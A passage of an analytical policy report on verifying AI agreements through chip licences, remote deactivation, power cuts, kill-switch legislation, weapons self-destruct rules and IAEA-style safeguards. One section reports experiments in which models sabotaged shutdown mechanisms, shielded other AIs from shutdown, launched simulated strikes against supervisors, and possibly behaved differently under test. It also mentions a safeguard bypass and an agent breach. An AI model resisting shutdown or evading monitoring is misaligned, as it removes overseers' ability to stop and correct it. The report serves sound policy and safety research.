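The argument is good if the locks hold, but they are most likely to fail on missing chips. Aarne and Petrie say that early enclosures could not be considered perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access, which is why they want random inspections, and nobody can inspect a missing chip. A government that had already defeated the locks would agree to the refusal of licences for missing chips as readily as an honest one. Refusing the licences would probably limit what the chips could do, but it would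 not show where they were or who had taken them.

An off-switch therefore verifies very little by itself, though it can help inspectors get evidence from other sources. Petrie and Aarne, like CNAS, see licences as a way to secure cooperation. A chip would receive its next licence only after auditors had received evidence that its recent use was within the rules. That evidence would still have to come from attestation, records or inspection, and it would be no more reliable than those methods.

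### Remote deactivation in MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has published a draft treaty that combines remote shutdown with inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

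Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities and accept continuous on-site verification there. The draft lists methods that the coalition's technical body might use, including inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. It also lists "remote deactivation capabilities" that would let an Executive Council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". The council could therefore act without first proving a breach.

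If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, a separate paragraph requires the owner to power off the hardware, and inspectors or other approved means must continually confirm that it stays off. Scher and colleagues explain that current technology probably has security weaknesses that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Until better devices exist, they see a choice between permanent on-site monitoring and keeping the chips off. They hope that mature on-chip mechanisms could later replace much of the human presence on site.

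The draft also counts a defective or surplus chip as working until the technical body has certified its destruction. An owner's statement that the chip no longer works does not change its status, and by the same reasoning, neither would a record that someone sent it a shutdown command.

The council's voting rules weaken the option of remote deactivation. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and all its "proactive" decisions would need consensus. As written, this appears to let either country block the deactivation of its own chips. The council could delegate the decision to the technical body, but each member would keep a veto. Remote deactivation would then be more useful against other states in the coalition than between the United States and China, the two that matter most. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does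 not yet exist and propose to build up to it in stages.

### Cutting the power instead

Governments can already stop a data centre more simply by cutting off its electricity. This works on every chip in the building, whatever its age or maker. Inspectors can confirm the shutdown with ordinary instruments, and at a large site the fall in power use and heat may be visible from outside. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives data-centre-level restrictions its highest rating for readiness, meaning that they face no technological hurdle. It rates restrictions built into chips "Low" because they lack even functional prototypes.

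A power cut, however, stops medical research and customer services along with a forbidden training run, whereas a licence could in principle stop only one owner's chips or one kind of work. Unless somebody guards the supply, the owner can also reconnect the building, install generators or take the chips elsewhere, while a licence requirement applies wherever the chip is. A foreign government normally needs the host state's consent to cut the power, unless it is prepared to use sabotage or force.

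For large declared sites, a supervised power cut is the better choice today. It needs no new chips, and the inspectors who watch the power supply also verify the shutdown. Licences would be most useful where inspectors cannot go, such as at a hidden site or after a theft. They could also make a supervised shutdown last longer, because under the embedded design, chips that had lost power would need new licences to work again, even if the owner restored the supply.

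### Lead times and chips already in use

A licence that permits a set number of operations depends on secure metering, which Ansari rates as "requires R&D". Estimates of the time needed vary with the route taken and the opponent the security must withstand. The CNAS report gives two sets of figures for different levels of security.

| Estimate | Developing the feature | Getting it into enough chips |
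|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as reported by Ansari | 18 months to 4 years | About 4 more years |
| CNAS, as read by Scher and colleagues, for security against a state that cheats in secret | 2 to 5 years, or months for weaker versions | Perhaps 4 years with new chips |
| Petrie and Aarne, for hardware built into new chips | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 more years |

The last row adds up to between 3.7 and 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Integrated hardware will miss the 2027 target. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, their range would put the changeover between late 2030 and late 2034. By then governments may already be losing their leverage over chipmaking.

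Adding the feature to existing chips would be faster than building it into new ones. Scher and colleagues think states could do this in one to two years if they were already tracking the chips. Petrie and Aarne believe a tamper-evident enclosure for existing machines could be ready in one to three years, and they describe a $10 million to $100 million programme to develop a working flexHEG. The added parts would be easier to separate from the chip than built-in ones. New firmware would be quickest, but it would depend on the limited physical security of the chips in use, and owners might choose not to install it. Somebody would therefore have to find the chips and supervise the installation, which requires much of the access that a remote off-switch was supposed to make unnecessary.

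Some chips would escape any such programme. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census could find the great majority, because a fairly small number of companies own them and keep records for export controls. They consider it very difficult to prove that no government has a secret data centre. Hidden older chips could still train smaller models and run existing ones after the changeover times in the table, which measure only when older chips stop being useful for the most advanced models.

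Breaking a strict limit also takes few unlocked chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 1,600 would reach it in about a week. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 such chips is probably quite easy to find, but that it is "unclear" whether one with 1,000 would be.

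## Shutdown requirements for AI models and autonomous weapons

A shutdown requirement in a law or treaty obliges whoever runs an AI model or fields an autonomous weapon to keep a working means of stopping it, and may let a government order a shutdown. The operator usually controls the switch, whereas an operating licence lets an outsider stop a chip by withholding a signature. Other states therefore want evidence that the switch exists and works. Inspectors could plausibly gather this evidence for a model on a company's servers, but it is much harder to see how they could for a weapon in combat.

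### Hosted models and copied weights

Most people who use a leading model send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The weights stay on those servers, so the provider can stop the model for everyone by refusing requests or shutting the servers down.

Nobody can shut down every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights or a thief has copied them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once the weights are public, though he thinks export controls can still help at the right points in the chain. The journalist Tony Peng argues that a US ban on open-weight models would only stop law-abiding Americans, because the weights are "shared globally in minutes". Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* disagrees with Peng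 and compares his argument to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding.

A ban might well reduce the use of a dangerous model by keeping big companies from hosting it, but it would do little for verification. A state could promise that its companies would stop offering an open model, and others could check by trying to buy the service. But the state could not credibly claim that the model had stopped running, because no one would know where all the copies were.

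An off-switch in the chips could in principle stop copies of a model that the developer cannot reach. It would have to either detect the model or stop all work on the chip. Whoever held a copy could also move it to older chips without the switch.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of two models

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

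The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In their tests, the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's own tests, in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order could not restrict. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

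The shutdown was fast and thorough, although blunter than the order required, but it would have been poor evidence for another state that the models were off. Anyone could confirm that the models no longer answered the public, but no outsider could tell whether Anthropic or the US government was still running them internally, and an order about foreign access gave neither a reason to stop. The partial release might even have alarmed a rival, because for a few days only American institutions had access to a model with strong hacking abilities. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the "trusted" companies and agencies allowed back first were all American.

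The legal basis was also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for when to use it. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest, complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It said it would support letting the government block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

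By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had described the administration's approach as a "de facto" licensing system for models. The government had not published the framework behind it, and Conner could not establish whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Foreign inspectors might need such access to test a model's off-switch.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

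The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 23 July 2026 by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would put a shutdown power into law. The text printed ten days earlier covers a system if its training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

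Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. In writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. The department would have to weigh the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure as well.

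The department could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The list of covered incidents includes unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and the model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system. The June withdrawal would probably not have qualified, because a reported way to bypass a model's safeguards is not on the list.

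The company would have to comply with the order even while contesting it. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would fail if officials did not answer within five days. The company could also appeal to a federal court within 60 days.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so defying an order would be ruinous. For a hypothetical company earning $50 billion a year, $20 million is about a seventh of a day's income. A company that size might be tempted to pay rather than obey, although the government could also go to court to make it comply.

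After a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, the bill requires the department to verify this by audit, telemetry (data the system reports automatically), on-site inspection or another forensic method. But it does not require shutdown rehearsals, so officials might discover a faulty switch only in an emergency. It also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of finding them.

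The bill also has gaps in coverage. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, so it might not cover the breach that prompted it. It also would not cover a military or intelligence agency that ran a model only for itself, and those are the users a rival state would worry about most.

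A treaty could adopt the bill's list of required abilities and let an international body audit them. The bill gives foreign inspectors no role and exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom-of-information laws. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the new session in January.

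### Whether models obey shutdown instructions

A provider does not need the model's cooperation to turn off its servers. The model's behaviour matters when the shutdown relies on software the model can alter, or when an AI agent is assigned to stop another system. It would also matter a great deal if a model had obtained its own weights and could run elsewhere, which the bill lists as a form of lost control.

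Tests show that AI models do not reliably comply with shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, each with a simple task to finish and a shutdown mechanism in its computing environment. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to complete the task. The results varied widely between models and also depended on how clearly and strongly the instruction to allow shutdown was worded. Models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer gives a model before the user's messages. A developer complying with a shutdown rule would naturally put the instruction there.

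Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions reduced resistance to shutdown in most models tested by the research group Palisade. Grok 4 was an exception, resisting 97% of the time, up from 93%.

*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes an April 2026 study of seven somewhat newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Researchers at two University of California campuses told models to carry out tasks that would shut down another AI, and some defied the instruction and protected the other system. Models have also disobeyed in simulated military settings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites 2025 experiments on twelve models by Xu and colleagues, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

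These models are all older than Fable 5, and their rates varied so much that applying them to a new model would be unwise. The rates do suggest that "the model must accept shutdown" is a poor treaty rule as it stands. An inspector would need to know which instruction the model must obey, where that instruction appears and during what kind of task. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. A rule requiring the provider to be able to cut off the model's computing from outside would be easier to check, because inspectors could order a drill and watch the machines stop.

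### Mines that must switch themselves off

Governments have already made an automatic off-switch compulsory for some anti-personnel mines. The requirement is in Amended Protocol II to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the same convention. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the protocol, though none belongs to the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

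The strictest rules concern anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up called self-deactivation, in which an essential part, such as a battery, runs down irreversibly. Together, the two features must leave no more than one mine in a thousand able to function after 120 days.

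If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10% of cases, the most its limit allows, and the back-up fails independently of it, the back-up can fail in at most 1% of cases to keep the combined failure rate within one in a thousand (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). A tester checking the combined rate directly would have to watch about 3,000 mines, without both mechanisms failing in any of them, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand.

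The protocol gives no outsider the right to run that test. Its parties report each year on the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, consult one another about problems, and agree to prevent and punish violations by people under their control. They could also postpone the self-destruct rules for up to nine years, as China chose to do. The protocol also requires anti-personnel mines to give a common mine detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron. This is easier to check, because anyone with a detector and a sample mine can do it.

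States' own tests can underestimate failure rates. The US General Accounting Office noted in 2002 that a contractor clearing part of Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War had reported far more dud American self-destructing mines than the military's tested failure rate implied. Those mines predated the protocol, but a treaty that relied on national test results would have the same problem.

The precedent is still partly encouraging because a mine's timer has no key holder and needs no radio link, so an enemy cannot block the stop signal or send a false one. Armies also want the timer to work because their own troops may have to cross the same ground. Some single-use drones also stop without a signal, when their battery or fuel runs out. Crews can recharge a reusable drone, so its battery does not set the same limit, and a software update can remove any time limit that exists only in code.

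### Commitments on autonomous weapons

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is the closest thing to an international promise about deactivating AI weapons. States that endorse it say they should have safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding, sets no limit on failure rates, and gives nobody the job of checking compliance.

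The Geneva talks have produced similar proposals, though none is binding yet. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended rules that would ensure human supervision of autonomous weapons and "timely intervention and deactivation". In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles that included self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms among the possible precautions. The chair's negotiating drafts of 2025 dealt with limits on a weapon's targets, area and period of operation.

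Such rules would also be hard to apply when a weapon loses radio contact. One reason to give a weapon autonomy is that the enemy may jam its radio, and a jammed weapon cannot receive an order to stop. It could be built to shut down whenever it loses contact, but then the enemy could disable it by jamming. A limit on how long it can operate would avoid this dilemma and be simple to write into a treaty, but it would not prevent mistakes the weapon makes before the limit runs out.

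Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not mention a shutdown mechanism. Permissive action links could block an unauthorised launch, but they would not show whether the official who supplied the code had simply followed a machine's recommendation. The statement gave neither country a way to verify the other's compliance, and neither did the later understanding between Trump and Xi.

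### Sealed records of human control

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper by Gubrud and Altmann for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposes a way to check after an attack whether a human controlled the weapon. A state would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and the command the operator gave. It would also compute a cryptographic code from the record so that later changes could be detected, much as a data centre's recorders could hash its traffic. If somebody alleged that a machine had chosen the target on its own, the state could open that record alone to investigators, who would recompute the code to confirm that nobody had altered it.

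This approach lets the state keep its secrets unless there is a dispute, and even then it has to reveal only one engagement. Missing records would also be informative. If a missile destroys a truck and the state has no sealed record of the attack, it would need to explain why.

But the code shows only that the record has not changed, not that it was true when the state made it. A military that wanted to cheat could record commands from an invented operator. Even a real operator who approved a target every five seconds on a computer's advice would leave a complete record of human commands, although few people would call that control. The treaty would have to say how much time and information an operator needs, and investigators would have to check the records for both.

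The records are also better for verifying a rule about how states use weapons than a ban on possessing them, because a drone that has always waited for a human command may have an autonomous mode that nobody has switched on. A state at war is unlikely to open its records before the fighting ends, so the method could help to assign blame but would come too late to meet Nitze's standard of timely detection.

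### Changed software and swapped chips

Inspecting the weapon itself in peacetime would give earlier warning, if the results stayed valid. Attestation could ease Mittelsteadt's worry about software changes after an inspection, but it covers only the processor that produces the attestation, and technicians could replace that processor during a war.

If inspectors had approved 5,000 drones and replacing each control unit took an hour, a hundred technicians could convert the whole fleet in 50 hours. These figures are invented. Armies constantly repair and modify equipment in wartime, so the work need not look unusual. Once a war had started, the inspectors would probably have gone home, and the state might have left the treaty.

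A flexHEG would be meant to resist this kind of interference, but Aarne and Petrie want international oversight to concentrate on the most powerful AI chips and think states could probably exempt consumer graphics processors. They accept that some people would still get hold of small amounts of unregistered computing power, because this would probably not prevent control of the most powerful models. Small amounts are enough for weapons, however. A drone that recognises vehicles may need only one modest processor, so an exemption for consumer chips could exclude the drone from oversight altogether.

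The protective enclosure is another difficulty. It erases its secrets when it detects tampering, which may be acceptable in a data centre, where the chips stay still. On a battlefield, a hard landing or a shell fragment might trigger the erasure, and few armies would accept a weapon that disabled itself for that reason. A state that builds its own drones could also keep a production line for versions without the enclosure.

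Aarne and Petrie leave future negotiators to decide which chips should count as relevant to AI. They expect any technical threshold to be imperfect and want states to monitor and renegotiate it. They also leave open who should design the protections. They doubt that existing commercial security parts would satisfy rival governments, and consider a joint design or one in which each bloc supplies overlapping components. They suggest that broad verification of AI chips could support targeted checks on military systems, which would shift some verification from the weapon to the data centres where its models are trained. This might detect a large military model but could miss a small one for recognising targets.

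Secrecy also makes direct inspection hard, because the code that would show whether a human gives the final command may sit beside code that shows how the weapon finds its targets or copes with jamming. Nuclear inspectors sometimes avoided this problem by measuring something physical. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent yet. Researchers can look inside a neural network for the causes of its behaviour, but their methods do not give conclusive evidence that experts generally accept.

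The Oxford group's scheme for data centres is also hard to apply to weapons, because it needs a fixed building to monitor. A drone operates out of sight of any inspector, and its owner may not recover it.

An opponent can sometimes examine a weapon's wreckage and learn which processor it carried, and occasionally which software. A state that swapped its chips would therefore risk exposure once it had used the weapon. But the opponent would get the evidence only after the attack, and other states would have to trust the opponent not to have tampered with it.

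## Comparison with IAEA nuclear safeguards

Most plans for verifying an AI agreement borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its methods, called safeguards, produce only evidence. Inspectors report to the agency's Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the United Nations Security Council. Ansari points out that the agency works by consent and cannot disable a nuclear plant remotely. An AI agency that could shut down chips when compliance was in doubt, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, would have a power the IAEA has never had.

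### How safeguards work

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. It has a core group of about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sends into the field.

IAEA safeguards start with a declaration. According to the agency's safeguards glossary, a state describes each facility's layout, the material it will hold and how that material will move through it. The agency uses this information to decide where to take measurements and to list the equipment the facility cannot run without. States are supposed to send the first details as soon as they decide to build a facility.

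Inspectors then check the state's accounts against what they find, which is called material accountancy. For each part of a plant, over a set period, they calculate

M = B + I − O − E.

The material unaccounted for (M) is the starting stock (B) plus what came in (I), minus what went out (O) and what remains at the end (E). In a store of numbered fuel assemblies, M should be exactly zero. In a plant that handles powder or liquid, it rarely is, because every measurement has some error. If a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1%, the accounts could be wrong by 8 kg, which is roughly enough for a bomb.

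Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring everything at each visit. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it. While both remain intact, the IAEA has what it calls continuity of knowledge. A person with cutters could still break a seal, but inspectors would see that it had been cut. The agency verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

Besides routine inspections, the IAEA makes short-notice visits in states that apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency wider access to information and places. Inspectors can get in within 24 hours, and sometimes with two hours' warning. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 of these visits that year, out of 3,011 checks in all.

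Inspectors also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloths, which laboratories search for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment changes the mix of isotopes in uranium, so a particle can reveal that a plant enriched uranium further than its owner declared, even if the material left the building long ago.

### Quantity and timeliness goals

The agency plans its inspections around two figures. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The conversion time is an estimate of how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA uses these values:

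| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in fresh compounds such as oxides | The same | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

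The IAEA's quantity goal at a facility is to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material during the accounting period. Its timeliness goal is to rule out a sudden diversion of that size, which requires checks during the period. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that detection should take about as long as converting the material into weapon components, or longer where the agency has already concluded that a state has no undeclared material. The traditional intervals between checks are a month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

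A monthly check does not quite meet that standard for metal. By the agency's estimate, a state that took highly enriched uranium metal the day after a visit could finish the weapon parts before the next one. But the estimate is deliberately cautious. It assumes the state has already built and tested everything it needs, and it leaves out transport and final assembly.

Negotiators on AI have no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, which is 8 kg. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which cap the computation in a training run. Their caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. An AI cap would also need regular revision, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

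Conversion time is easier to apply to AI. It would be the shortest time a cheater would need to finish a forbidden run on the chips it might plausibly have hidden. For the 10²⁴ ceiling, that is about a week with 1,600 H100s.

### Which methods carry over to AI

| IAEA practice | Closest AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of a plant's design | Declaration of data centres, chips and planned training runs | An operator can give a data centre a new task without rebuilding anything |
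| Material accountancy | A chip register and accounts of chip time | Inspectors can count chips later, but somebody must record their use as it happens |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident enclosures, attestation and cameras | A sealed drum can sit untouched, but a chip has to keep working and exchanging data |
| Short-notice inspection | Visits to data centres and chip factories | A visitor may learn secrets that are easy to copy |
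| Environmental sampling | Measurements of power and heat | They reveal that machines are running, but not what they compute |

IAEA-style accounting works best for counting AI chips. They are separate objects that come from a few factories, so a register of them resembles the accounts for numbered fuel assemblies. Chip time is more like powder in a nuclear processing plant, because small errors add up. If 1% of the chip time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s were unaccounted for, that would equal 1,000 chips running continuously, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days.

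Ansari treats power monitoring as the counterpart of environmental sampling, but this overstates the similarity. A cloth wiped over a surface can pick up traces of enrichment that ended years earlier, while a finished computation leaves no such residue on the chip or in the building. Ansari also notes that border guards can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, whereas a smuggled chip emits no radiation.

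The trained model is the hardest thing to account for. Inspectors can find the shortfall if a state removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

Baker was more hopeful in a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, which Ansari quotes. He argued that, with certain preparations, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. He could well be right about known data centres, but the preparations include much of the equipment that engineers have yet to build.

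### The case for tamper-evident chips

Ansari's case for chips that are tamper-evident, like an IAEA seal, rather than tamper-proof rests on separating three kinds of adversary.

Companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting rules would mostly change software or disguise their work. Ansari thinks existing security features could in principle deal with them. Well-funded groups without state backing could buy laboratory equipment and physically attack selected chips. Ansari has more confidence in one strong enclosure against these groups than in the thousands of tiny locks of the embedded off-switch design, which may be too small to hold adequate defences.

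Ansari accepts that a state with a specialist chip laboratory could defeat the protection on individual chips, but not on thousands unless it had inserted a flaw during production. If a team needed a week to alter each chip, 100 teams would need almost two years to alter 10,000, and the work would be hard to keep secret.

The aim is to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminals, and to make sure that a state's interference leaves traces. Inspectors could find those traces by cutting open sample chips or by checking the chips on site against the register.

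The argument from scale is persuasive for large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but weaker for other violations. Aarne and Petrie point out that a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or using a model, and that one might be enough to get a powerful model's weights out of the protected system. An inspector who found that chip six months later could prove the breach but could not retrieve the copies.

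### What a random sample can catch

Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on a random sample of newly made flexHEG devices, perhaps one in 1,000. Testers would look for unexpected behaviour, check that the device disables itself when somebody interferes with it, and compare detailed images of the chip with the approved design. If a cheat has compromised n devices and the testers pick each device with probability p, their chance of picking at least one compromised device is

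P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fraction p = 0.001 of devices is compromised and n = 1,000 are sampled at random, the chance of picking at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report mislabels this formula as the chance of picking none, which is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 37%. The footnote still gives the correct chance of catching the cheat, 63%.

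The chance of detection depends heavily on how many devices a cheat needs to compromise. Testing the same sample would catch a cheat who had compromised 3,000 devices 95% of the time, but one who had compromised 100 only about 10% of the time, and one who had compromised a single device one time in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of catching 100 compromised devices, testers would have to examine about 3% of the total. In a production run of a million, that is 30,000 devices instead of 1,000. Those devices would be worth more than $900 million at the 2025 price of an H100, and some of the tests would destroy them.

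The formula also assumes that testers recognise every compromised device they examine. If they missed half of them, the chance of catching a cheat with 1,000 compromised devices would fall from 63% to 39%. Aarne and Petrie also want random inspections after installation. If testers missed none, a second independent sample of the same size would raise the chance of detection from 63% to about 86%.

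These odds are not unusual in nuclear inspection. The IAEA's glossary describes a fresh-fuel check with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects. The number of checks also looks manageable. *How to Catch a GPU*, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Examining one in 1,000 would take about 20,000 checks, fewer than the number of seals the IAEA verified in 2021. Checking a seal is much quicker than imaging a chip, however.

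### Equipment that both sides can trust

Inspectors need instruments, but the host fears that equipment brought by the inspectors will leak its secrets, and the inspectors fear that equipment supplied by the host will report whatever the host wants.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States and Russia worked with the IAEA in the Trilateral Initiative and considered whether to let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled warheads. A radiation detector could confirm what was in a closed container, but its full reading would also reveal details of the weapon's design. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The reading stayed inside the instrument, which displayed only whether the object had passed agreed tests, such as whether it contained weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass.

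This protected the host, but the inspectors could no longer tell a real result from a light that always showed "pass". Britain and Norway later designed and built an information barrier together so that both would understand every part. Random selection can also help. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical instruments, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host had rigged one of the ten, the inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding it, provided they could recognise the change. However, they must not take away the instrument they used, because it might have stored secret data.

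The Trilateral partners demonstrated promising prototypes, but the governments did not agree to use them, and the IAEA never carried out inspections under the scheme.

The data-centre gateway that releases only hashes would be an information barrier for AI. Its task is harder than that of the nuclear version because it must handle enormous amounts of traffic continuously, while a warhead detector makes one measurement and gives a yes or no. Aarne and Petrie see a similar problem with cameras. They suggest that a trusted party could install cameras to show whether anyone opens the machines, but the pictures must not reveal anything about the computation.

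For the chips, Aarne and Petrie describe a way for two rival blocs to share equipment that neither fully trusts. Each bloc would make its own security processor to the same specification, and all data would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. To protect the part that compares the outputs, the blocs might also build separate enclosures, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie hope the duplication would add no more than a few per cent to the cost of the chip.

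Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not have blocs build each other's licence-checking processors, because a deliberate flaw there could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

### Finding undeclared data centres

All this equipment monitors chips that inspectors already know about. *How to Catch a GPU* distinguishes this task from preventing the diversion of new chips and from finding existing chips that someone has hidden. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become unmanageable as violations require less computation.

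Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and the large data centres that Epoch had identified housed only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for big sites and used public sources, so a treaty body with legal powers would find many more. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a determined effort would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

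Large data centres are easier to identify by satellite than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

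Those results are for sites that nobody tried to conceal. If a state did try, *How to Catch a GPU* would not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty is several hundred times too low for the satellite method to be reliable.

The IAEA also depends on outside help to find secret sites. Aarne and Petrie note that intelligence agencies have identified undeclared nuclear facilities for it to investigate, and they expect the same for AI. However, inspectors may still find particles at a secret enrichment plant after its owner has emptied it, whereas removing the chips from a data centre leaves only the building and its power supply.

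### Iran's withdrawal of consent

Most of these methods work only while the host allows them. According to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), Iran accepted the most intrusive inspections anywhere under the 2015 nuclear deal, with seals, cameras, sensors and daily visits. The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

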